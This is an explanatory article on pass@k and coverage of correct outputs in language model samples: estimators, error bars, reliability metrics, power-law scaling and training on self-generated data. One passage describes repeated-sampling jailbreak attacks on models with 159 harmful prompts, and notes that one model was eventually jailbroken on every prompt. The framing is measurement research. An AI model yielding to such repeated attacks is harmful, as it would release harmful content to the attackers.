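# Coverage of correct outputs in a language model's samples, and training on self-generated data

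## What it means for a model's samples to cover a correct output

A language model generates its response to a prompt piece by piece, usually with some randomness, so two runs on the same math problem can end in different answers. On a hard problem, most runs may fail while an occasional one succeeds. A model covers a problem if at least one of a fixed number of runs is fully correct, and its coverage is the share of problems it covers. Coverage matters to anyone who can generate many answers and check them. It also matters for training, because developers now train models on the models' own outputs, and the results depend on what those outputs contain.

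### From tokens to whole responses

A language model generates text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word, or punctuation, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, typically tens or hundreds of thousands. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, based on the prompt and the text generated so far. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The software then draws one token at random with those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until the response ends.

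Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens along a response gives the probability of the response as a whole. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ of $L$ tokens,

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}).$$

A language model implicitly assigns a probability to every possible response. The set of possible responses is called the response space, and one complete response drawn from it is called a sample, or rollout.

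Two settings change the draw. The first is temperature, a number that divides the scores before the softmax. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case with four candidate tokens whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

| Temperature | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
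| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

A higher temperature gives less likely tokens a greater chance of being sampled. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most likely token, so the response to a given prompt never varies, barring hardware noise.

The other setting is top-p, also known as nucleus sampling. It keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold, sets all the others to zero and rescales. With a threshold of 0.8 and a temperature of 1, the toy case keeps only the first two tokens, at about 76% and 24%. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, proposed the method after finding that GPT-2, a model of that year, fell into repetitive loops when the software searched for the most probable text and drifted into incoherence when it drew from the full distribution. They blamed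 the incoherence on the tail: tens of thousands of tokens, each unlikely, that together come up too often. (The "p" in top-p is just this threshold. It has nothing to do with the success probability $p$ used from here on.)

### Why fully correct outputs can be rare

The size of the response space doesn't by itself make correct responses rare. Hydari and Iqbal count about $9.5 \times 10^{93}$ possible sequences of only 20 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000, but a model concentrates its probability on a tiny part of that space, and a problem usually has many correct responses. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, points out that programs with different variable names, formatting or even algorithms can all meet one specification.

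The bigger obstacle is that a long response can go wrong in many places. If a solution takes 200 steps and each succeeds with probability 0.99, the whole solution succeeds with probability $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%. At 0.95 per step, it succeeds only about 3.5 times in 100,000, which is almost 4,000 times less often.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve the formula for the number of steps. If each step succeeds with chance $q$, the chance of finishing without error falls to $s$ after roughly $\ln s / \ln q$ steps. That chance falls to 50% after about 69 steps when $q$ is 0.99, and after about 693 when $q$ is 0.999. Gains that look negligible on a single step can therefore make long solutions reachable.

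The arithmetic assumes that every step is equally hard, that errors are independent, and that the model never repairs a mistake. None of these assumptions is quite true. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that the result is too pessimistic, at least when the steps are tokens. In its account, a text's coherence depends on only a small fraction of its tokens, and models routinely revise earlier interpretations, so a 1% error rate per token doesn't mean a long output will fail.

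Experiments on multi-step tasks mostly show a departure in the other direction. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that matched words to integers and asked them to keep a running sum, a task that needs neither planning nor outside knowledge. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, and it fell further when the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier steps. The planted errors did not have this effect on models that reason at length before answering. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of long agent runs, mean accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of a run to 0.44 in the last. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on repetitive tasks, accuracy over the whole sequence stays nearly perfect up to some length and then collapses faster than a constant error rate would predict.

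A task's length can affect accuracy even on its first steps. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, ran four preregistered experiments on two open reasoning models. In each experiment, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which were the same in both versions of the task. Much of the drop came from the longer lists in the prompt.

As for repair, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Something flagged a deviation during 31% of the runs, but no response removed the faulty state. The sample includes only failed runs, so it leaves out every run that recovered and can't show how often repair succeeds.

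The formula is best used to illustrate why long correct outputs can be rare. Finding out how rare they are for a given model and prompt requires sampling whole responses and checking them.

### Success probability, pass@k and coverage

Fix a model, a prompt, the sampling settings and a standard of correctness. The success probability $p$ is the chance that one sample is correct, which is the sum of the probabilities of all the correct responses. If $k$ samples are independent, all of them fail with chance $(1-p)^k$, so the chance that at least one is correct is

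$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each sample is correct with probability $p = 0.02$, pass@1 is 2%, pass@10 is 18% and pass@100 is 87%, so 100 samples will usually include at least one correct output.

For a set of problems, pass@k is the average of this quantity over the problems, and pass@1 is ordinary average accuracy. The order of operations matters here. Take two prompts, one with $p = 0.5$ and one with $p = 0.01$. Their average accuracy is 25.5%, and putting that average into the formula gives a pass@10 of 95%. Computing pass@10 for each prompt and then averaging gives 55%, because the easy prompt soon has nothing left to gain while the hard one has barely started. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) makes the point in general: the textbook curve is an upper bound, and real coverage runs below it whenever samples are correlated, as they are when problems differ in difficulty. (Nobody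 knows $p$ exactly in practice. The usual estimator, from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), has a section of its own below.)

The success probability depends on the sampling settings as well as the model. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured it for four models, typically with 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 or more temperatures. Nearly every question followed one of two patterns. In the first, the answer at temperature zero was correct, and raising the temperature only lowered the success probability. In the second, the answer at temperature zero was wrong, and the success probability rose from zero to a single peak and then fell as the temperature increased. For questions of the second kind, drawing more samples at temperature zero would only repeat the same wrong answer.

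*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) defines coverage as the share of problems that at least one of the generated samples solves. Pass@k is the expected coverage with $k$ samples. Coverage can rise greatly with more samples. On a set of competitive programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B had a coverage of 0.02% with one sample and 7.1% with 10,000. Coverage does not measure whether anyone could pick out the correct sample.

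A second measure counts the cost of finding a correct sample. The expected number of draws until the first success is $1/p$, and Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, define response coverage as the average of this number over prompts:

$$C = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{p(x)}\right].$$

Despite the name, smaller is better. The two prompts above need 2 and 100 samples on average, so $C = 51$. Someone who looked only at the average accuracy of 25.5% would have guessed about four. The hard prompt supplies nearly all of $C$ and almost none of the accuracy, and two models with equal accuracy can differ enormously in $C$. (The coverage profile, a related measure that matters when choosing a starting model, keeps a whole curve in place of one average.)

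Huang and colleagues use $C$ because it bounds the failure rate of best-of-N sampling, which draws $N$ samples and returns the one with the highest score. If the scores are right, the chance of returning an incorrect response is at most $C/N$. This bound is loose, but $C$ is the only number about the model needed to compute it. For the two prompts and $N = 100$, the bound allows 51% failures, while the actual figure is 18%.

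### Why nobody can observe a probability of zero

If any prompt had $p = 0$, $C$ would be infinite, but the softmax never outputs an exact zero. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) notes that it therefore gives every finite response that the generation rules permit a positive probability, however small. Brown and colleagues infer that such a model would reach perfect coverage with unlimited samples. This is true, but it isn't useful because it is equally true of a model that emits random tokens. Top-p sampling does create real zeros by cutting tokens off, but anyone can change that setting.

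Sampling also can't establish that $p$ is zero. If $p$ is one in a thousand, 1,000 samples will all fail 37% of the time, and if $p$ is one in ten thousand, they will all fail 90% of the time. When $p$ is far below $1/n$, $n$ samples rarely include a correct one, so a coverage figure means little without the number of samples. The claim that a model cannot solve a problem means that no correct output appeared in a given number of samples, such as 64 or 10,000.

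A model that scores zero on a test can still improve with reinforcement learning, as Qu (2026) found in *Primitives and Paths*. Qu taught three small models two operations on strings of digits, but never how to combine them, and then drew 64 samples on each of 150 test problems that required combinations. All three models scored zero. After identical reinforcement learning, two of them still scored zero, while the third, Gemma-3-1B, averaged 48%. The likely reason, based on its training logs, is that Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training prompts at least once before the reinforcement learning began. The task is artificial and the models are tiny.

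### How samples become training data

Training adjusts a model's parameters, which shifts probability from some responses to others. The base model is the model before the training step under discussion. A verifier marks a sample correct or incorrect, and can be a program, a proof checker, an answer key or another model.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example responses by raising the probability of each, token by token. It is called rejection sampling fine-tuning when the examples are the model's own samples that a verifier has accepted. A prompt adds no training examples if the verifier accepts none of its samples.

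Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better one labelled. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on these pairs without a separate reward model, by raising the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. If both responses are wrong, the model can learn at most which mistake is preferable.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model generates a batch of samples, a verifier scores them, and the update makes the rewarded samples more probable. The updated model generates the next batch. Huang and colleagues observe that, in the simplest version, the estimated update is zero unless the batch contains a correct sample.

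Many such methods also penalise the model for drifting from its base. The usual yardstick is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a given prompt, it is a sum over all possible responses $y$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the trained model $\pi$ and the base model agree, and it grows as $\pi$ puts more probability on responses that the base model rarely gives. Suppose the base model answers correctly with probability $p = 0.02$. If training makes every answer correct and keeps the proportions among the correct responses, the divergence is $\ln 50$, about 3.9. For $p$ equal to 3.5 in 100,000, it is about 10.3.

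All these methods can repeat and reweight the outputs they sample. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) notes that extra passes over a stored set of samples cannot add one that is missing. This leaves open how far a model can learn from what it can already sample.

In the experiments in *TRUER* (2026), which proposes a reinforcement learning method, the base model gave at least one correct answer in 32 samples for 330 of 370 mathematics questions. Most of the extra correct samples after training came from those 330. Training also added fifteen questions to the set with a correct answer and removed five. It is hard to say whether the base model could already solve the fifteen, because a model with a 0.01 chance of success per sample fails 32 times in a row 72% of the time. The same uncertainty is part of a wider dispute about what reinforcement learning adds.

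## Estimating pass@k from a set of samples

The success probability $p$ is unknown in practice, so anyone who wants pass@k has to draw samples and count. The usual procedure is:

1. Fix the prompt, the temperature and top-p, the maximum response length and the verifier. Changing any of them can change $p$.
2. Draw $n$ independent samples for each problem, with $n$ at least as large as the largest $k$ of interest. (Going beyond $n$ takes a forecast, which is the subject of the next section.)
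3. Count the correct samples, $c$. A response that runs into the length limit normally counts as incorrect.
4. Convert $n$, $c$ and $k$ into an estimate for each problem, then average over the problems.
5. Report the estimates for a range of $k$, with error bars, along with everything fixed in step 1.

### Where the metric came from

The metric began in program synthesis. Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019), in *SPoC*, built a system that translated pseudocode into C++ line by line, and measured its "success rate at B", the share of test examples for which it found an accepted program within B trials. In each trial, the system compiled a candidate program and ran it on some public test cases. The success rate was 44.7% with 100 trials, compared with about 25% for the most probable translation alone. The system tried candidates roughly in order of decreasing probability, so the trials weren't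 random samples.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, OpenAI's paper on its Codex model, applied the idea to independent random samples. On HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written programming problems with unit tests, Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. Three example problems in the paper had per-sample success probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With 100 samples, Codex is almost certain to solve each of the first two at least once and has about a 39% chance of solving the third.

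### The unbiased estimator

The simplest way to estimate pass@k is to draw exactly $k$ samples per problem and check whether any is correct. The estimate is right on average but noisy, since each problem contributes either 0 or 1. The Codex paper instead drew 200 samples per problem and used all of them to estimate pass@k for $k$ up to 100.

Take any $k$ of the $n$ samples. They are $k$ independent draws, so the chance that they include a correct one is exactly pass@k. This is true of every possible choice of $k$ samples, so the share of choices that include a correct one also equals pass@k on average. That share is easy to compute. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to choose $k$ samples without replacement, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ of them contain only incorrect samples, so the estimate is

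$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

If fewer than $k$ samples are incorrect, every choice of $k$ samples includes a correct one and the estimate is 1. The binomial coefficients are very large for $n = 200$, so software usually computes the fraction as a product, $\prod_{i=n-c+1}^{n}(1 - k/i)$.

Suppose 2 of 10 samples are correct and $k = 5$. There are 252 ways to choose five samples, 56 of which miss both correct ones, so the estimate is $1 - 56/252 = 0.778$. Substituting the observed rate $c/n = 0.2$ into $1-(1-p)^k$ instead gives a biased estimate, 0.672.

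If $p$ really is 0.2, the true pass@5 is 0.672, and the plug-in estimate is the better one for this batch. Another batch of 10 samples might contain one correct sample or four, so the table shows both estimates for each possible count.

| Correct samples out of 10 | Chance of this count if $p = 0.2$ | Plug-in estimate | Unbiased estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.7% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 26.8% | 0.410 | 0.500 |
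| 2 | 30.2% | 0.672 | 0.778 |
| 3 | 20.1% | 0.832 | 0.917 |
| 4 | 8.8% | 0.922 | 0.976 |
| 5 or more | 3.3% | 0.969 or more | 0.996 or more |
| Average | | 0.594 | 0.672 |

The plug-in estimate averages 0.594, well below the truth, because pass@k flattens out as $p$ grows, so an unlucky batch lowers the estimate by more than a lucky one raises it. Plugging in $c/n$ is equivalent to drawing five times from the same ten samples with replacement, and drawing a sample again adds no new chance of success. The Codex paper found that the gap doesn't fully close even when $n$ is more than five times $k$. A model can therefore seem to improve when only $n$ has increased.

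### What zero successes show

If none of the $n$ samples is correct, the estimate is 0 for every $k$ up to $n$. To see how large $p$ could still be, find the value at which $n$ straight failures would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

This 95% upper bound is about 1.2% for $n = 256$ and 26% for $n = 10$. At the 1.2% bound, pass@256 would be 95%, so a model that fails a problem in all 256 samples might still usually solve it in another 256.

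Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that when $c = 0$, the usual estimate of the standard error is also zero, even though $p$ may not be. A table entry of 0.0 ± 0.0 can therefore describe a problem that the model solves once in a hundred attempts.

The bound is also meant for a single problem picked in advance. If 100 problems all have $p$ at 1.2%, about five of them will show no success in 256 samples each, and a set of problems selected as unsolvable because they had no successes would wrongly include those five.

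### How temperature and prompts move the result

The best temperature is higher for larger $k$, because higher temperatures give more varied samples and only one of them has to be correct. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. The Codex paper also plots a curve that uses the best temperature for each $k$. No single temperature produces this whole curve, so it shouldn't be compared with one measured at a fixed temperature.

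The effect of temperature also differs between models. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, in each of twelve configurations, for 60,000 runs in all. Each task requires fixing a real issue in a software repository. With one set of agent software, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks per attempt at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% at temperature 0.2 and 63.8% at 0, a difference well within the noise.

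Temperature 0 didn't make the runs repeatable either. In one case, two runs of the same model matched for 93 tokens and then phrased the next step slightly differently. One run then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

Small changes to the prompt may matter as much. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pass@k*, tested the same model under two agent names in its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's request. With eight samples on each of ten tasks, the estimated pass@5 was 0.988 under one name and 0.793 under the other. The gap amounts to about two tasks out of ten, which is weak evidence of how much a name usually matters but still a good reason to publish the exact prompt.

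### When attempts are not independent

The estimator needs $n$ separate attempts at the whole problem. Jiang and colleagues describe the mistake of setting $n$ to the number of unit tests run on one program and $c$ to the number that pass. A program that passes 4 of 10 tests then gets a "pass@5" of 0.976, even though the program is a single failed attempt. In their simulated benchmark, this mistake produced scores of 0.96 to 0.98, while the correct scores were 0.00 to 0.12.

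With agents, one attempt can change the files or accounts that the next attempt relies on. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes that the estimator is valid when earlier attempts leave the external state unchanged for later ones. *ThunderSync* (2026), a paper on faster reinforcement learning for agents, meets this condition by resetting the environment and the agent's history for every attempt and giving no attempt feedback from an earlier one. Its protocol repeats an attempt only if the infrastructure failed, and counts refusals and exhausted budgets as failures. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows, counts system errors as failures too. Either rule can be reasonable, but counting system errors as failures measures the model and its servers together.

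The success rate for retries that use feedback needs a different name from pass@k. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026), a study of theorem proving, reserves "pass@k" for independent draws. For runs in which later attempts can build on earlier ones, it uses "sequential pass@k" to mean the share of runs that succeed within their first $k$ attempts.

Attempts can also share a hidden condition. Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time in a good session and 10% of the time in a bad one, and half of all sessions are good. A single attempt succeeds half the time. At least one of five attempts succeeds 97% of the time if each attempt has its own session, but only 70% of the time if all five share one. An estimate from samples that all share a session applies to the shared case, even if users will make each attempt in a separate session. *When More Sampling Hurts* found almost no such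 dependence between attempts at the same problem in the released sampling logs it examined, so the concern is greater for agents in shared environments than for plain text sampling.

### Error bars and the choice of n

How much uncertainty a score carries depends on what it is supposed to describe. For a fixed set of problems, the only uncertainty comes from the random samples, and enough sampling removes it. If the problems stand in for a wider class, there is also the luck of which problems ended up in the set. Milletarì and Kundu separate the two. For average accuracy over $M$ independently chosen problems with $n$ samples each,

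$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{M}\left(V + \frac{W}{n}\right),$$

where $V$ is the variance of $p$ between problems and $W$ is the average of $p(1-p)$. More samples per problem reduce only the second term. If $p$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, that term is already just a tenth of the first at $n = 20$, and from then on only more problems will help much.

In a simulation with 20 problems and 20 attempts at each, Milletarì and Kundu got a standard error of 0.073 with this method. Treating all 400 attempts as independent gave 0.025, about a third of the proper figure.

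The same split applies to pass@k, but the sampling noise now depends mostly on the ratio of $k$ to $n$. For one problem, the worst-case standard error is 0.5 when $k = n$, roughly 0.33 when $k = n/2$ and roughly 0.22 when $k = n/4$. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) reports worst-case 95% margins of ±2.0 points for 32 samples and $k = 16$, and ±1.4 points for 128 samples and $k = 32$, on the 974 problems of the coding benchmark MBPP. On a 30-problem mathematics competition, the margin for 32 samples and $k = 16$ would be about ±12 points. Drawing two to four times as many samples as the largest $k$ is a sensible default, if the budget allows.

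Estimates from few problems and attempts have wide intervals, even with better statistical methods. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) fit a distribution of success probabilities to all the problems at once. With 30 competition problems and five attempts at each, their 95% intervals for metrics at $k = 60$ were 25 to 30 points wide. They recommend the unbiased estimator when $n$ is at least $k$, and the fitted distribution when $k$ exceeds $n$ and for intervals.

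Even these intervals can be too narrow if the problems are related. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) studied benchmarks that contain several variants of each source question. After a correction for the shared sources, nominal 95% intervals for pass@16 contained the true score 85% of the time with 20 sources and five variants of each, and 76% of the time with 10 sources and ten variants of each.

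Comparing two models on the same tasks is easier, but it often takes more than one run of each. In the SWE-bench experiments, the highest and lowest single-run scores for the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at a typical level of noise, detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs per agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36.

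*Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends ranking models by Bayesian estimates of their success probability, with credible intervals, instead of by pass@k. In its tests on competition mathematics, these rankings stabilized with far fewer samples. With a uniform prior, the method orders models exactly as average accuracy does. That ordering suits a leaderboard, but it doesn't show which model has greater coverage at $k = 100$.

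### Measuring reliability with pass^k and Cover@τ

Someone who deploys a customer-service agent needs it to succeed every time. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for such agents, introduced pass^k, the chance that all $k$ attempts succeed. For one problem, pass^k is $p^k$, and the same counting argument gives the unbiased estimate $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. Pass^k can be much lower than pass@k. In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' configurations, DeepSWE-preview had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%.

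Plugging in $c/n$ for the success rate biases the pass^k estimate upwards. *One Success Isn't Reliability* uses the plug-in estimate anyway because the unbiased one is zero whenever $c$ is below $k$. This keeps some information about individual tasks but overstates the average. With 10 successes in 20 attempts and $k = 5$, the plug-in estimate is 3.1% and the unbiased one is 1.6%.

Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, propose Cover@τ, the share of problems with a success probability of at least $\tau$. They illustrate it with two imaginary models. Model A has $p = 0.5$ on every problem, while model B always solves half the problems and never solves the rest:

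| | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 97% | 3% | 100% | 0% |
| Model B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds. For a single problem, $1-(1-p)^k$ is the integral of its own derivative, $k(1-\tau)^{k-1}$, from 0 to $p$. Averaging over problems gives

$$\text{pass@}k = \int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,\text{Cover@}\tau \; d\tau.$$

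For $k = 1$, all thresholds count equally. As $k$ grows, the weight shifts towards thresholds near zero. Half of it lies below 0.067 for $k = 10$, and below 0.007 for $k = 100$. Pass@k at large $k$ therefore measures how many problems the model solves at least occasionally, and depends little on how reliably it solves them.

Dragoi and colleagues consider pass@k at large k misleading when a problem has few possible answers. In one of their test sets, the answers take only 30 different values, and the model they started from reached a pass@k of 100% with 8,192 samples. Random guessing among 30 values would reach 99.9% with 200 guesses. The objection is weaker for long programs or formal proofs, which are much harder to guess correctly.

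Cover@τ is also hard to estimate from few samples, because it requires an estimate of $p$ for every problem. With 32 samples, a single success gives an observed rate of 3%, so the estimate of Cover@0.01 is the same as ordinary coverage. Low thresholds require many more than $1/\tau$ samples per problem.

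## Forecasting coverage for more samples than were taken

The unbiased estimator works only for $k \le n$, but coverage is often needed at much larger $k$. A company that has tested a harmful request a few hundred times may want to know how often it would get through in a million attempts. A team planning reinforcement learning may want to know how many samples a hard prompt needs to produce a correct one. Both have to extrapolate, and the answer depends mostly on problems that the model has rarely or never solved.

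### Measured curves

Brown and colleagues measured the coverage curves that most later work tries to explain. They took 10,000 samples per problem on four sets of mathematics and programming problems, and 250 on SWE-bench Lite, where each sample is an agent's whole attempt to fix a software issue. Coverage rose smoothly for almost every model. The exceptions were the eight Pythia models on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. Their coverage stayed at zero through 10,000 samples, perhaps because they had seen little code in training.

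Coverage curves for newer models extend to fewer samples. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses up to 1,024 samples per problem. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports 32 runs of GPT-5 on 290 very hard mathematics problems.

| Model | Problems | Coverage with 1 sample | Coverage with the most samples | Source |
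|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000) | Brown and colleagues |
| Pythia-160M | MATH | 0.27% | 57% (10,000) | Brown and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250) | Brown and colleagues |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | AIME 2024 | 15.7% | 90.0% (1,024) | Cheng and colleagues |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | AIME 2025 | 12.0% | 76.7% (1,024) | Cheng and colleagues |
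| GPT-5 | FrontierMath | 29% | 46% (32) | Epoch AI |

Some of the late gains in the AIME rows may be luck, because answers in that competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Models don't guess at random, but 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer 64% of the time. Lucky guesses are unlikely on FrontierMath, where answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions.

A stronger model reaches most of its final coverage early. In *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling*, Song and Zheng (2026) sampled Qwen3.6-35B-A3B 2,048 times on each of the 30 problems of AIME 2026. Coverage was 87% after the first 20 samples and 97%, or 29 problems, after all 2,048.

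Brown and colleagues found that a simple formula fits most of their curves:

$$\log(\text{coverage}) \approx a k^b,$$

with $a$ and $b$ both negative. For Gemma-2B on CodeContests, the two endpoints alone would give $a \approx -8.5$ and $b \approx -0.13$, and a forecast of about 14% with 100,000 samples. The fit is worst on MiniF2F-MATH, where the model writes formal proofs.

Under the formula, every model's coverage also approaches 100% as the number of samples grows, which can make forecasts too high. For example, a curve of this form through GPT-5's scores at 1 and 4 samples would forecast 54% coverage at 32 samples, 8 points above the actual figure.

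In Brown and colleagues' data, models from the same family had coverage curves of similar shape, shifted horizontally when the number of samples was plotted on a logarithmic axis. If one model needed ten times as many samples to raise coverage from 20% to 40%, others in its family needed roughly ten times as many too. Measuring coverage over many samples from a small, cheap model may therefore help to forecast coverage for a larger one in the same family, though the evidence comes from only a few families.

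### Why a benchmark improves more slowly than its problems

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each sample, the chance that $k$ samples all fail is $(1-p)^k$, which shrinks exponentially with $k$. A benchmark's failure rate, 1 − pass@k, is the average of these chances over its problems, and it can shrink far more slowly. The table compares three imaginary benchmarks. In the first, every problem has $p = 0.1$. In the second, $p$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the failure rate is $\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\,dp = 1/(k+1)$. The third is like the second, except that $p = 0$ for a tenth of the problems.

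| Samples | $p = 0.1$ everywhere | $p$ uniform on [0, 1] | Uniform, but 10% impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 50% | 55% |
| 10 | 35% | 9.1% | 18% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 0.99% | 10.9% |
| 1,000 | about $10^{-46}$ | 0.10% | 10.1% |

The second benchmark has five times the average accuracy of the first, yet it has the higher failure rate from 34 samples onwards. After $k$ samples, the model has almost certainly solved any problem with $p$ well above $1/k$. The unsolved problems are mostly those with $p$ below about $1/k$, which make up a share $1/k$ of the total when $p$ is spread uniformly. The chance that any given problem remains unsolved still falls exponentially with $k$, but however large $k$ is, some problems have $p$ below $1/k$.

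The same reasoning works for other spreads. Suppose that near zero the density of $p$ is about $C p^{b-1}$, for a positive $b$ (from here on, $b$ is this exponent). *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives a short derivation that substitutes $z = pk$ and uses $(1-z/k)^k \approx e^{-z}$:

$$1 - \text{pass@}k \approx C k^{-b} \int_0^\infty e^{-z} z^{b-1}\,dz = C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b}.$$

The integral $\Gamma(b)$ does not depend on $k$, so the failure rate falls as a power law. Multiplying $k$ by ten divides the failure rate by $10^b$. A small $b$ means that many problems have success rates near zero, so the failure rate falls slowly. Halving it takes $2^{1/b}$ times as many samples, which is twice as many for $b = 1$ and about seven times as many for $b = 0.35$.

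Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, proved the converse, that under mild conditions a benchmark follows a power law with exponent $b$ only if the density of $p$ has this form near zero. They also tested the explanation on Pythia models solving 128 MATH problems and on attempts to jailbreak several commercial and open models with 159 harmful prompts. The curve for each problem or prompt was exponential, while most of the averages followed power laws.

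The exception was Llama 3 8B Instruct, whose average failure rate under jailbreaking fell faster than any power law. Attackers had jailbroken it on every prompt within the sampling budget, so few prompts had $p$ near 0. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) gives the general condition under which this happens. If the density of $p$ vanishes quickly enough near zero, the average failure rate falls faster than every power of $k$.

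A good fit to an average curve doesn't by itself support this explanation. Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, fitted Brown and colleagues' curves with a beta distribution, a two-parameter family on the interval from 0 to 1, and got exponents of around 0.35. Levi also fitted them with a model in which the attempts are correlated and later ones add less and less. The problem-by-problem curves favour a spread of difficulty, as does the finding in *When More Sampling Hurts* that repeated attempts at a problem are almost independent.

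Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that success probabilities are spread this way because benchmark designers aim for a range of difficulty and because researchers are more likely to write about tidy power laws. If so, the exponent depends on both the model and the set of problems, and there's little reason to expect it to be the same for another set.

Average accuracy isn't enough to forecast coverage, which also depends on how accuracy varies across problems. Song and Zheng cut 40% of the width of some of Qwen3.6's internal layers. If the cut had made all problems harder by the same factor, coverage on AIME would have been 92%. It was 63%, because the cut affected some problems much more than others.

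### The ceiling

If the model never solves a share $\pi_0$ of the problems, coverage levels off at $1 - \pi_0$. Levi's formula includes such a ceiling as a separate factor. With a budget of 10,000 samples, a problem with $p = 10^{-12}$ is in practice one the model never solves.

As Epoch AI repeatedly doubled the number of GPT-5 runs on FrontierMath, coverage rose by 5.4, 4.5, 3.3, 2.1 and then 1.5 percentage points. Epoch AI extrapolated this decline and estimated that coverage would stay below 50% however many runs were taken. Coverage would also level off at about 50% if each further gain were 71% of the one before, as the last one was.

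Epoch AI then picked ten unsolved problems at random and ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each, and it solved none of them. This is good evidence against there being many unsolved problems with $p$ near 1%, but weak evidence about problems with $p$ near 0.1% or below. Epoch AI therefore doesn't rule out very slow growth with no ceiling.

A measured ceiling on coverage can come partly from errors in the benchmark or from the limit on response length. With 10,000 samples per problem, Llama-3-70B-Instruct solved all but one of Brown and colleagues' 128 grade-school problems, and that one had a wrong answer key. After Song and Zheng removed 30% of the expert modules from Qwen3.6, the model solved 29 of 30 AIME problems with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, and all 30 when they doubled the limit.

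A ceiling estimated from one model's samples also applies only to that model, so it can't anticipate gains from its successors. On FrontierMath's hardest tier, which has 48 problems, all models together had solved 13 before GPT-5.2 Pro raised the count to 17, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* puts the count at 20, including one problem that GPT-5.4 solved only during ten extra runs.

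### Forecasting methods

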